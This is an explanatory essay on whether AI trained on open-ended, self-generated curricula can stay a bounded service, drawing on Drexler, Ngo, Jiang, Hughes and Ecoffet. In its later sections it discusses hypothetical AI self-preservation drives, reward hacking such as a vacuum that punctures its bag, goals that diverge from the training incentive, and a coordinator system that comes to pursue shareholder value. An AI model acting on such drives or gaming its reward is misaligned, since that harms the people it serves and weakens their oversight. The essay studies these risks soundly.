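# Keeping AI services bounded when they are trained on open-ended curricula

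## What bounded services and self-generated curricula are

A bounded AI service is an AI system that does a specified job with limited resources in limited time. Machine translation is the standard example, since the job ends once the system has translated the text it was given. A self-generated curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that the training process produces, so no person has to write or choose each one. Such a curriculum is open-ended if it keeps producing tasks that are new to the learner and within its reach, with no fixed stopping point.

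The idea of bounded services comes from a debate about the safety of advanced AI, in which some writers hoped that many limited systems could do the work that others expected of one very powerful agent. Self-generated curricula come from machine learning, where researchers noticed that a learner stops improving once it has mastered the tasks it has, and that people write new tasks slowly. A developer who wants a limited product may find that the best way to train it is to let it practise on tasks that nobody has listed in advance. It is not obvious that the product is still limited afterwards, and the answer depends largely on what "limited" means.

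### Drexler's definition of a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. He argues that general ability could come from a growing stock of services, including the service of developing new ones. In the older picture, it comes from a single machine with its own goals that improves itself until it outdoes people at everything. Developers typically optimise services, he says, to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Contributors to the discussion forum LessWrong turned that phrase into a one-sentence definition and contrasted such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

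Translation is Drexler's main illustration. A translation system takes one string of text and returns another, which ends the episode. But the knowledge that helps it translate well has no clear limit. Translating a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of chemistry, and translating a novel takes some grasp of motives and cultural references. Drexler suggests that deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and engineering could all improve the output, and that developers could train on text collections of indefinite size and breadth. Google had already trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a single version with 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) handled twelve language pairs. The training data, the objective and the limits on resources defined the task implicitly, without a formal specification of what it means to translate.

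The definition restricts the job a service does but not the knowledge behind it. It also restricts the delivery of a service far more than its development. Drexler notes that developers can use far more information, computation and time to build a service than a typical use of it takes. He adds that development can itself be a service with an episodic task, meaning one that has a beginning and an end, such as designing and training a translation system. An open-ended curriculum fits that description badly because nothing in it marks where the episode ends, so somebody has to choose the end point.

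### How a system learns from tasks

Most work on self-generated curricula concerns reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The learner, usually called an agent, finds itself in some situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is simply a number that measures success at the task. Its policy is the rule that leads from situations to actions; strictly, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it computes. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more probable. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of

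$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. A developer can use the checkpoint, which stays the same even if training continues. Drexler relies heavily on this separation between learning and using what was learned. A trained agent uses its skills without receiving any reward, and each released version of a system can be fixed software even while the process that produced it keeps learning. The ability to learn and the competence that results are hard to separate in people, and he thinks this is why discussions of "intelligence" so often confuse them.

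### Three ways a curriculum can generate itself

A curriculum is the sequence or changing mixture of tasks on which a system trains. When people have to supply the tasks, this becomes a bottleneck. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) called this "the problem problem" and coined the word autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that arises when several learners adapt to one another. Later writers, including Jiang, use the word more broadly for any curriculum that an algorithm generates during training.

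Leibo and colleagues mainly had competition in mind, and they explain it with the board game Go. Suppose one player places black stones alone on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a learner who has found it has nothing more to learn. If a second player joins with white stones, the same grid becomes a game that has occupied people for millennia, because each player's improvement changes what the other has to be good at. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, usually from a little earlier in training, so it is neither far too strong nor far too weak.

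A curriculum can generate itself without being open-ended. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that learns to beat rock with paper can then be beaten by scissors, which can be beaten by rock, so the same three challenges repeat forever. A learner that forgets how to beat its own earlier versions can fall into a similar loop in a much more complex game, which is why designers of successful self-play systems keep many varied old versions as opponents.

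A curriculum can also come from an environment generator, a program that picks or builds the next training task. In Jiang's thesis, a task is one setting of an environment's free parameters, such as the positions of the obstacles in a maze, and the task space is the set of all possible settings. Random sampling wastes most of the effort in a large task space because few settings teach the agent anything at its present level. The generator instead searches for tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. A common measure is regret, the gap between the agent's score in an environment and the best score any policy could get there. Regret is zero for a maze the agent already solves perfectly, and also for a maze with no exit, where no policy could score higher than the agent. It is high for mazes that have a solution the agent has not found.

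The best possible score is usually unknown, so these methods must estimate regret. One of the simplest in Jiang's thesis, Prioritized Level Replay, returns to environments where the agent's predictions of its own future reward were furthest off. Another, ACCEL, makes small edits to environments with high regret and keeps the edited versions that also have high regret. It starts with nearly empty mazes and produces complicated ones as the agent improves.

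Language models have made it possible for one model to both set the exercises and do them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for programming. The model proposes a short program with an input, a Python interpreter runs it to check that it works and to get the right answer, and the same model then attempts the exercise. Depending on the exercise, the model must find the output of a program for a given input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

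A right answer earns the model a reward of 1 as solver. Its reward as proposer depends on how often it succeeds over several attempts at the exercise. If $s$ is the share of successful attempts, then

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, an exercise that the model solves twice earns a reward of 0.75. One that it always or never solves earns nothing, just as mastered and impossible tasks score zero under regret. The formula gives its largest reward to exercises that the model only just manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe the scheme as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight earns 0.875, while four earn 0.5.

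### A formal definition of open-endedness

What would it take for a process like these to count as open-ended? Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a test with two conditions. A system produces a sequence of outputs, which they call artifacts. An observer who has seen the outputs up to time $t$ predicts the output that will appear at a later time $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over whatever is random in the outputs. The sequence is novel if

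$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

That is, freeze the observer's knowledge at any time $t$ and pick any later output: some output later still will be harder for that observer to predict. The sequence is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ between } t \text{ and } T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

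which means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given future output better. The system is open-ended, for that observer, if and only if both conditions hold.

As a simple example of the inequalities, suppose a generator builds one maze a day, and each maze contains every earlier kind of obstacle plus one new kind. An observer who has watched through day $t$ knows $t$ kinds. The maze on a later day $T$ contains $T$ kinds, so the observer fails to foresee $T - t$ of them, and that number can serve as the error.

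| Observer watched until | Error for maze of day 30 | Error for maze of day 40 | Error for maze of day 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Day 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The error rises along each row, which is novelty, and falls down each column, which is learnability. If the generator had only 40 kinds of obstacle, the observer who stopped watching on day 10 would miss 30 kinds on day 40 and on every day after that. The error would stop rising, so the generator would no longer meet the novelty condition. Hughes and colleagues would call this generator finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of 40 days. They reserve "infinitely open-ended" for systems that meet both conditions over any horizon.

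They use a television set to show why both are needed. A screen of random static is learnable, because the observer gradually works out its statistics, but after that no later frame is harder to predict than an earlier one. If someone keeps switching the set to a new channel unrelated to the previous ones, the observer keeps being surprised, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

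Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds them surprising and can learn the principles behind them. A mouse could learn nothing from them, and a vastly more knowledgeable being would find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority, partly because people have to oversee such systems.

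Whether a system is open-ended also depends on what one counts as its output. For a training run, Hughes and colleagues usually take the outputs to be the successive policies, in effect the checkpoints. Open-endedness is then a property of the run, because the two inequalities apply to a sequence and cannot be true or false of a single checkpoint. An open-ended process can therefore yield a limited product, but does not have to. A released system that goes on learning, or that stores notes and changes its behaviour in response, produces a new sequence, which must be tested separately. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) apply the same two inequalities to agents built on language models. They place systems along a range from static models, through models with persistent memory, to fully open-ended agents.

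### Task spaces that run out and task spaces that do not

In the maze example, how long the curriculum could continue depended on the stock of obstacles. Jiang makes the corresponding distinction for curricula in general. A generator that looks for tasks at the edge of the agent's ability will eventually run out of them if the task space is exhaustible, but the curriculum can continue forever if the task space contains unlimited complexity.

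The size of a task space is a poor guide to which situation one is in. DeepMind trained its agent AdA in a simulated 3D environment with 25 billion possible task variants, which combine different landscapes with different games. According to Hughes and colleagues, the novelty of what AdA could do began to level off after about a month of training, because the tasks were not varied enough and the agent's neural network was too small. Billions of variants may contain far fewer distinct lessons, and a network with too few weights can stop learning while useful tasks remain. Even an infinite space can be uninteresting, as in Jiang's example of the set of all real numbers, which supplies new items without end.

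Jiang does not claim to know how to represent a task space that covers everything of practical importance, but the thesis offers one candidate: the set of all environments that someone could write as a program. The exercises of Zhao and colleagues come from a similar but narrower set. They are Python programs that give the same output every time and use no forbidden packages. Python programs can be any length, so this space is infinite in principle. In practice, it is limited by how much text the model can write in one go, but that limit is distant.

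### Four claims in the word "bounded"

Someone who says that a trained system is bounded may be making any of four claims:

- It is bounded in training: its training tasks came from a limited set.
- It is bounded in capability: its abilities are limited, and in particular it has few off-purpose capabilities, meaning abilities that its stated job does not need.
- It is bounded in aims: the objectives it pursues are limited in scope and time, so that it works towards finishing the present job and towards nothing beyond it.
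- It is bounded in use: the people who run it allow it only a limited role, with certain inputs, tools, permissions and time.

Limits on training and use are the easiest to check, because a developer can, at least in principle, find them in a specification. Capability has to be tested, and testing gives much stronger evidence that an ability is present than that it is absent. Aims are the hardest to check, since an outsider has to infer them from behaviour.

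Drexler defines bounded services mostly by how they are used, not by how they are trained. Behind this definition is his view that systems which developers optimise for episodic tasks need not have open-ended goals, however intelligent they are. He allows a translation system unlimited knowledge but expects it to lack skills far from its job, such as guiding a vehicle. A general-purpose chatbot that a firm uses only to translate invoices would be bounded in use but would still have skills far from that job.

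#### A chess program trained by self-play

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Hughes and colleagues count self-play systems of this family as open-ended for human observers, because their successive policies keep surprising experts, who can also learn from them. Yet the training is bounded, because every task is a game of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$, which is finite but far too many to visit. The rules were also fixed before training began. Within those rules, the curriculum changed considerably. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaZero favoured certain openings midway through training and dropped them by the later stages.

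AlphaZero's chess network takes in a board position and returns preferences over moves and an estimate of who will win. No amount of chess could teach it to write a letter, because it has no channel for text. But nothing in the set-up stops it short of perfect play, and it beat the strongest chess program of its day. A claim about bounded capability can concern breadth or level, and self-play within fixed rules limits only breadth. That limit applies to the trained player and not to the method, since the same architecture also learned shogi and Go.

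AlphaZero's aims also look bounded, because every game ends and training scored only the result. Whether its use is bounded depends on the operator. DeepMind used 5,000 of its custom chips to generate games and another 64 to train the network, but a user of the finished program supplies only the computation for each move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, reports that it searches 80,000 chess positions a second, so a limit of one minute per move caps the search at about 4.8 million positions. An operator could also set the same checkpoint to analyse one position with no time limit. The weights, training history and aims would be the same, but the system would no longer deliver a result in bounded time, so it would not be a service in Drexler's sense until someone stopped it.

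#### An agent trained in generated 3D worlds

AdA's training tasks also come from a finite space, but that fact is much less informative than it is for chess. Anyone who knows the rules of chess knows roughly what every chess task is like. Nobody has looked through AdA's 25 billion combinations of landscape and game, and an automatic procedure chose which ones the agent met, based on how much it stood to learn from each. AdA's training is bounded in the sense that one could write down the generator's rules, but nobody knows all the tasks those rules can produce.

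The contrast with chess is sharper in capability, because the agent was meant to be broadly capable. As training went on, it could handle more and more environments that its developers had held out of training, some on the first attempt and others after a few tries. A limited task space therefore produced abilities that extend beyond the training tasks, although all of them are abilities to act inside a simulator. Each task has its own goal and lasts for one episode, so each objective is bounded, but the objectives don't all belong to a single job.

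AdA also has no client. Drexler says that not every action performs a service, and an agent that explores test worlds for a research paper is a marginal case at best. An agent can have bounded aims and still not be a service if it has no specified task that someone needs done.

#### A coding model that writes its own exercises

Zhao and colleagues began their main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, an existing language model with seven billion parameters, and a variant of it for programming. The claim of bounded capability was therefore false before the first exercise, and practice on code then raised the models' scores in mathematics as well. The claim about training is also weak. The ban on certain packages protects the machine that runs the programs, and the requirement of repeatable output keeps the answers checkable, but neither rule limits how complex the exercises may become. Zhao and colleagues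 say the loop of proposing and solving can repeat indefinitely.

The model's aims are difficult to judge. As solver, it is rewarded for one answer to one exercise, which is as narrow as the result of a chess game. As proposer, it is rewarded for exercises it can learn from, so training also makes it better at extending its own training. Either reward may or may not leave the model with anything that could be called an aim. If Drexler is right that reward shapes behaviour during training and plays no part afterwards, reading the reward formula will not settle the question.

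Bounding the use, by contrast, is straightforward. A company could take one checkpoint, let it answer one programming question at a time, cut it off after thirty seconds and give it no network access. That product would meet Drexler's definition of a service, because it would deliver a bounded result for a specified task with bounded resources in bounded time, but it would not satisfy the claims about training and capability. Drexler expected something close to this when he wrote that open-ended learning can develop skills for bounded tasks.

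## Whether open-ended training can produce a bounded service

Drexler thinks that it can. He gives his reasons in several chapters of *Reframing Superintelligence* and never numbers them, but together they make an argument with five premises:

1. Learning and competence are separable, so an agent that learned by trial and error need not keep learning while it works for a client.
2. Human-like skills do not bring human-like goals with them.
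3. Developers can move skills from an open-ended learner into a compact system.
4. Optimising a system for a bounded task, with a charge for resources, removes abilities that the task does not need.
5. The application limits what the system does, however much it knows.

Suppose a firm wants to sell a robot that loads dishwashers. It trains an agent in a simulator that keeps generating new houses and chores, because it expects an agent that has practised in a million kitchens to cope with the next one. The trained agent can also open doors, climb stairs and find things that people have put away. Each premise gives the firm some reason to think it can still sell a bounded service, but some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

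### Learning can stop when the work starts

Even a person can stay competent without continuing to learn. Drexler gives the example of an expert who takes a drug that stops him from forming long-term memories. He could still solve hard problems, and his colleagues would still recognise his intelligence. With software, many copies of a system can do the work while a central training process learns from their pooled experience, and every copy then downloads the new version. Drexler thinks that people who overlook this separation between learning and competence imagine intelligent systems as more changeable, and so less controllable, than they have to be. On his view, the dishwasher robot can stop changing once the firm ships it.

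Richard Ngo, who had discussed Drexler's model with him for several months, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a system that picks up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would have to retrain it. Such a system would no longer look like a service. He concludes that meta-learning, in which training produces an ability to learn, fits Drexler's model badly.

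Meta-learning also complicates the separation. A network with fixed weights can still adapt during an episode by carrying information forward in its internal state. An open-ended curriculum tends to encourage this because the tasks keep changing, and an agent that can work out a new task during an episode, as AdA sometimes could, will score better.

The best reply is that this learning need not last. Digital memory is a distinct component, and an operator can clear it between jobs, so that the robot keeps nothing it learned in one kitchen when it moves to the next. The drawback is that the robot must relearn where things are at the start of every job. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026, Drexler accepts that lasting world models and accumulated skills will be valuable for complex work. He argues only that they do not require a lasting self with a drive to preserve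 itself. This is weaker than his 2019 claim, because a product that accumulates skills changes during use, whatever its aims. Developers can separate learning from use, but how often they will do so depends on how much their clients would pay for a robot that remembers.

### Whether goals come with the skills

Drexler knew that open-ended training fits his model poorly. Tasks in natural environments are often ill-defined, and by 2019 researchers were already building agents with a kind of curiosity, which the training algorithm encouraged to seek out new experiences. Other agents learned a model of their world and used it to plan, or imitated actions from videos. Drexler answers that curiosity, imagination and imitation can teach an agent an unlimited number of tasks while each task remains bounded, and that nothing in the process directly produces anything like a life goal. He suspects that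 people expect otherwise because they are thinking of animals, which evolved under competition, learn from individual experience and have one continuous body to keep alive.

*The Resource Frame* offers an explanation based on what each process selects for. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so animals' mental capacities exist because they supported behaviour that served those ends. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, selects weights for performance on training tasks, not for the system's own persistence. Drexler gives the example of a system that was trained to win a game but not to want to play often, or at all.

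Dan Hendrycks has argued the contrary. According to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, he holds that AI systems will undergo natural selection and acquire instinctive drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that the word "goal" has two meanings. An evolved creature has fixed drives that operate in every context and belong to a sense of self, while a digital system has narrow targets that depend on the context. He writes that no system built so far has drives of the evolved kind, and that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. That last point is true of a chatbot but proves little about an agent already running on a long job.

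The most serious objection concerns long jobs. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system must robustly pursue some target to do well at long-horizon tasks. Things go wrong over many dependent steps, so a system that reaches the end has to keep steering back towards something. The target need not be the one its trainers had in mind. Humans once behaved roughly as if they were pursuing genetic fitness, and it became clear only when their environment changed that they had been pursuing a messier set of things that used to go along with it. The dishwasher robot might similarly have learned to clear every surface it can see, which would have looked the same as tidying up in the simulator.

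Ngo argues, as a starting presumption, that agents produced by open-ended training would not be bounded in the way Drexler predicts, even if developers used them as services. People are the only example of general intelligence so far, and they learned through fairly unconstrained interaction with the world. Many machine learning researchers expect to get superhuman general systems in a similar way, by training agents in simulated worlds. Ngo's presumption rests on a single species, though, and Drexler considers that example misleading.

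Drexler's side can reasonably reply to the point about long horizons that an agent can pursue a goal intently for the ten minutes a job takes and be indifferent to everything afterwards. Being able to say which action would best achieve a result is also different from acting to achieve it. But the reply gets weaker as jobs get longer, and open-ended curricula are attractive partly because they can lead to long and difficult tasks.

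Much of the disagreement is about what each side has to prove. Drexler says that his opponents must show that dangerous autonomy emerges in all sufficiently capable AI, while he needs to show only that some architectures and development paths avoid it. That is a fair answer to people who think danger is inevitable, but it gives the firm little help in predicting how its one checkpoint will behave. *The Resource Frame* also lists reinforcement learning with environmental interaction among the ways goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour can arise, alongside imitation of the people in the training data. Drexler calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers can change. Training on an open-ended curriculum in a simulated house is one such choice.

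#### Drexler's warning about learning in the world

Drexler warns that skills can be dangerous even without troubling goals behind them. He worries less about expertise in theorem proving than about flexible, adaptive action in the physical world, which could disrupt anything from industry to warfare. Flexible action in the world of human information could be used for political manipulation, or simply to absorb people's attention. He mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to offer emotional support and to make conversations last as long as possible. He says that developing AI as services does not guarantee good outcomes, even when the intentions are good.

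By 2023 he was somewhat less worried about training in human-like environments, because language models had acquired broad knowledge and skills with little or no learning through action, which he had not foreseen. Incremental training on particular tasks seemed to him less hazardous than acquiring general skills through extensive, general reinforcement learning. Self-generated curricula make this somewhat less reassuring. Zhao and colleagues started with a language model that already had broad knowledge, then trained it in a reinforcement learning loop with no fixed end.

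Language models also brought a new difficulty, because they learn from text by people who want power and want to stay alive. Drexler conceded in 2023 that the models could readily act out the worst kind of agent, regardless of theoretical arguments about rational goals. He has since stressed that such patterns depend on context and that developers can modify them, which distinguishes them from an animal's drives.

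### Moving the skills into a compact system

Drexler offers a fallback in case he is wrong about goals and open-ended training yields an opaque agent that nobody trusts. A developer can use that agent's abilities to build a smaller system that keeps general learning ability but lacks the information, competencies and goals of a dangerous agent. He adds that extracting and refining skills from a trained system can be easier than learning them from experience alone.

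Drexler had explored this approach in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), as a way to reduce risk until more complete solutions were ready. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle of preferring the shortest description that does the job. In the 2019 version, AI systems compete to write what he calls learning kernels. A learning kernel is a compact program that, given computing power and auxiliary components, can produce systems for a whole range of tasks, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving. Developers test the kernels on demonstration tasks and keep the most compact one that passes. Drexler gives the criterion in words, and in symbols it amounts to choosing the kernel $k$ that minimises

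$$L(k) + \lambda\,C(k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_i(k) \ge p_i \ \text{ for every demonstration task } i.$$

Here $L(k)$ is the length of the program in bits, $C(k)$ is the computation it uses when it expands into working systems, and $\lambda$ is a small weight that rules out kernels that use excessive computation. $P_i(k)$ is the performance on task $i$, and $p_i$ is the pass mark.

Every fact inside the kernel adds to $L$. If a fact does not raise any score, or if later training data would supply it anyway, a rival kernel without it is shorter and wins. Drexler therefore expects the competition to remove geography, history, chemistry and virtually all other knowledge of the world, including anything that could support a harmful plan. A program can play Go superbly, for example, without containing the information that Go is a game. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to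 understand the internal workings of the kernel or of the systems that wrote it.

A penalty on length works well for keeping out large amounts of information, but dispositions can be short enough to get through. A general preference for staying switched on might take very few bits, whereas an encyclopedia takes billions. Drexler's premises suggest that such a preference would be inert in a system that knows nothing about switches, computers or people. But this protection lasts only until further training provides that knowledge, and a learning kernel is meant to be trained further.

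The firm also still has to train the kernel to turn it into a service. If it uses the endless supply of generated houses again, it will face the same question of whether the result is bounded, so the compact system helps most when the second round of training is narrow. Ngo gives a reason to think that even narrow training may produce fairly broad abilities. People use mostly the same faculties for most of their tasks, and if different AI services also need similar faculties, merging them into a single entity would probably be more efficient. The dishwasher robot has to recognise objects, plan a series of movements and recover when a plate slips, and those abilities are most of what it would need to do any other housework.

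Drexler can accept this much. He describes the limits of a system's competence as "fuzzy, yet bounded" and claims only that abilities far from its task will be absent. His claim allows for a dishwasher robot that can also lay a table, but not for one that can write malicious software. Researchers have tested how much of a skill survives a transfer, and what else transfers with it, by training one model to imitate another.

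### Whether optimisation removes the extra abilities

Drexler argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task limits a system's abilities and side effects, whereas writers on AI risk often treat strong optimisation as a danger because pursuing an objective harder may increase both. Designing a vehicle well for one purpose excludes much of what another purpose would need, so a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. Similarly, he writes that an efficient text-translation system "will never plan a vehicle path". Abilities take resources to acquire and run, so an optimiser that accounts for those resources will leave out abilities that don't contribute to the task.

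Drexler says this requires an objective limited in space, time and scope, and that the developer must penalise the system for the resources it uses and for unwanted effects. The penalties need not follow market prices, and a developer could set them high to shape the system. A developer can also withhold information, since what is absent from the inputs in both training and use will be absent from the outputs. The system may infer some of what was withheld, but there are limits. As Drexler says, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics that contains no language. Finally, under the right optimisation pressure, a system that can call on an efficient outside tool during training will not develop the same ability internally.

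The principle can be written as an inequality. Let $g_i(a)$ be the gain that ability $a$ brings on task $i$, and $c(a)$ the cost of having it. An optimiser that weighs gains against costs keeps the ability if

$$\sum_i g_i(a) > \lambda\, c(a),$$

where the sum covers every task that counts towards the objective and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the developer charges for resources. With invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$, three abilities might fare as follows.

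| Ability | Cost | Gain in translation | Gain in route planning | Kept if only translation counts | Kept if both tasks count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar of two languages | 3 | 9 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge of street layouts | 4 | 1 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Spatial reasoning | 2 | 1 | 6 | No | Yes |

The abilities an optimiser keeps depend on which tasks its objective includes. Knowing street layouts helps a translator a little, for instance with novels set in Paris, but not enough to justify keeping that knowledge. If the objective also includes route planning, the same optimiser keeps all three abilities.

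#### What happened to translation

Drexler's report came out before GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A single general language model can now translate, write code, summarise documents and answer medical questions. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had envisaged specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single general technology could now provide many of them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, attributes the mistake to the report's neglect of foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the essay, the report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A reply to the essay goes further and describes a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

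Drexler himself thought in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted the facts quite well, because companies were adapting general models to particular jobs through further training and written instructions. He concluded that general capabilities can support focused roles. But he conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also thought that somebody would probably build such agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

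Strictly, the sentence about translation and vehicle paths has not been refuted, because it concerns *efficient* translation systems. Nobody optimised a general language model for translation alone, so such a model belongs in the last column of the table. The expectation that developers would find this kind of efficiency worthwhile was wrong.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025), Drexler tries to explain why specialist models did not win out, since they should win easily on computing cost alone. The cost of training a model is proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training text. The best amount of text is itself proportional to the number of parameters, so the cost grows with the square of the model's size. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. The smaller models would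 have 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total, and they could do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

These sums leave out the experts that a specialised model needs. A cardiology model, for example, needs someone who knows cardiology to decide where it would be useful, choose its training data and judge its answers, and such people rarely work for the companies that build foundation models. Training one model on everything was easier to organise, and it worked unexpectedly well. Drexler says that in 2019 he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of these models.

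Drexler expects the balance to shift as AI systems learn to help experts build specialised models and to coordinate the results. General models would then specialise in understanding requests and delegating work. His best example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. The evidence for a wider shift in the industry is thin. It consists of a footnote of deployment examples that a language model compiled and that Drexler tells readers not to cite as facts. Biomni is evidence both for and against the shift, because its specialised tools depend on a general model to direct them.

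Open-ended curricula raise a more basic difficulty, because Drexler's claim requires a bounded objective and this kind of training doesn't have one. Suppose the firm's simulator picks new houses by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score on a chore. Any skill that reduces regret in any house then brings a gain, and the sum in the inequality covers more tasks as the curriculum goes on. Strong optimisation makes such an agent broader, and experiments with self-generated tasks have produced skills that nobody planned. The firm can apply Drexler's pressure only afterwards, when it optimises a system for dishwashers alone. It must then be able to move the skills it wants into a smaller system and leave the rest behind.

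### Letting the application set the limits

A system with many unneeded abilities might still be safe to use if its job confines it. Drexler's example is a translation system, which returns only text no matter how much knowledge it has. He says that restricting knowledge can restrict competence, but some tasks require broad, integrated knowledge of the human world. For those tasks, the limits have to come from focused training and from controls on the information, memory and resources the system receives.

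His later writing puts even more weight on the application. *The Resource Frame* describes organisations that separate planning, decision, execution and monitoring. Some models generate alternative plans, others help people assess them, and the systems that act have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". He adds that a smarter system is better in every role. The dishwasher robot could know how to climb stairs, and the firm would confine it to the kitchen.

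Translation may be an unusually easy case. Limiting the form of the output only weakly limits its effects, because a string of text can be a love poem or a program that somebody will run. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He also warns of enormous risks if the same kind of broad understanding served autonomous corporations pursuing profit without constraint.

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. It is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. For example, writing his essay required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on wide background knowledge, and he does not see how separate services could divide that work. Ngo objects to Drexler's reliance on modules whose roles people can specify, or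 at least understand, but not to modular systems in general. He argues that systems that learn their own internal structure already outperform those whose structure people designed.

Some person or system also has to assign work to the services. A service that combined others to carry out arbitrary tasks would need superhuman planning and a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need episodes of arbitrary length to complete complex plans, so it would no longer deliver its results in bounded time. Ngo expects firms to replace the people who assign the work, for efficiency. Once a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy one AI system proposes or on how another carries it out, there is no reason to keep the chief executive, and the owners may give the combined system an aim like maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous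 and considers it more relevant than other threats.

Drexler could answer that the coordinator may itself consist of bounded services. Ngo anticipates this and thinks the disagreement would then be about how much performance is lost by dividing the work. *Orchestrating Intelligence* partly addresses this by arguing that a coordinator mostly needs to know what to ask for, so developers could filter its training data heavily and still have a useful product. But the same essay warns that a model with minimal capabilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. A coordinator with narrow abilities therefore still needs restricted permissions, and the application's limits hold only as long as somebody maintains them.

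### Three levels at which intent can slip

Drexler's argument mostly concerns what developers can do with a trained system. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, look at the training process and ask how well anybody can steer it. They contrast directed search, in which a designer writes down the desired outcome as an objective and optimises it, with open-ended search, in which a designer sets up conditions and hopes that something good will emerge. In open-ended search, they distinguish three levels:

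- The ideal objective is what the designer has in mind, including the wish, often unstated, that nobody comes to harm.
- The explicit incentive is the pressure that the search actually applies, such as a reward formula or a rule that survivors reproduce.
- The agent's incentives are whatever the resulting agent in effect pursues, if the agent is itself able to learn.

The explicit incentive can depart from the ideal objective in any kind of training. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. In directed search, designers at least try to describe the goal in the incentive, whereas in open-ended search they often have to guess which conditions will eventually produce something that meets it. In the system of Zhao and colleagues, for example, the reward for proposing exercises favours those that the model can only just solve,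 and the formula has no term for usefulness to programmers. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy.

Ecoffet and colleagues use hunger to illustrate the gap between the explicit incentive and the agent's own incentives. Hunger led human ancestors to eat enough to survive and reproduce, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. They then treat evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive, survival and reproduction, has no obvious connection with that objective, yet it produced intelligent beings, who depart from the incentive when they use birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of this departure as fortunate, since a society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would discard justice and creativity as inefficient. For a firm that wants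 a dishwasher robot, however, such a departure is a risk, because an agent that develops incentives beyond the one it was trained on may also act outside its job.

This analysis most directly threatens Drexler's premise that skills arrive without goals, since human desires came out of an open-ended search whose incentive specified none of them. The analysis also weakens the claim that optimisation removes unneeded abilities, because the pressure in an open-ended search is not defined by the service's task and so cannot penalise abilities outside it. The plan to transfer skills is partly vulnerable, because a developer who copies behaviour from an agent with unknown incentives may also copy some of those incentives. The analysis does not affect the separation of learning from use or the limits that an operator imposes from outside.

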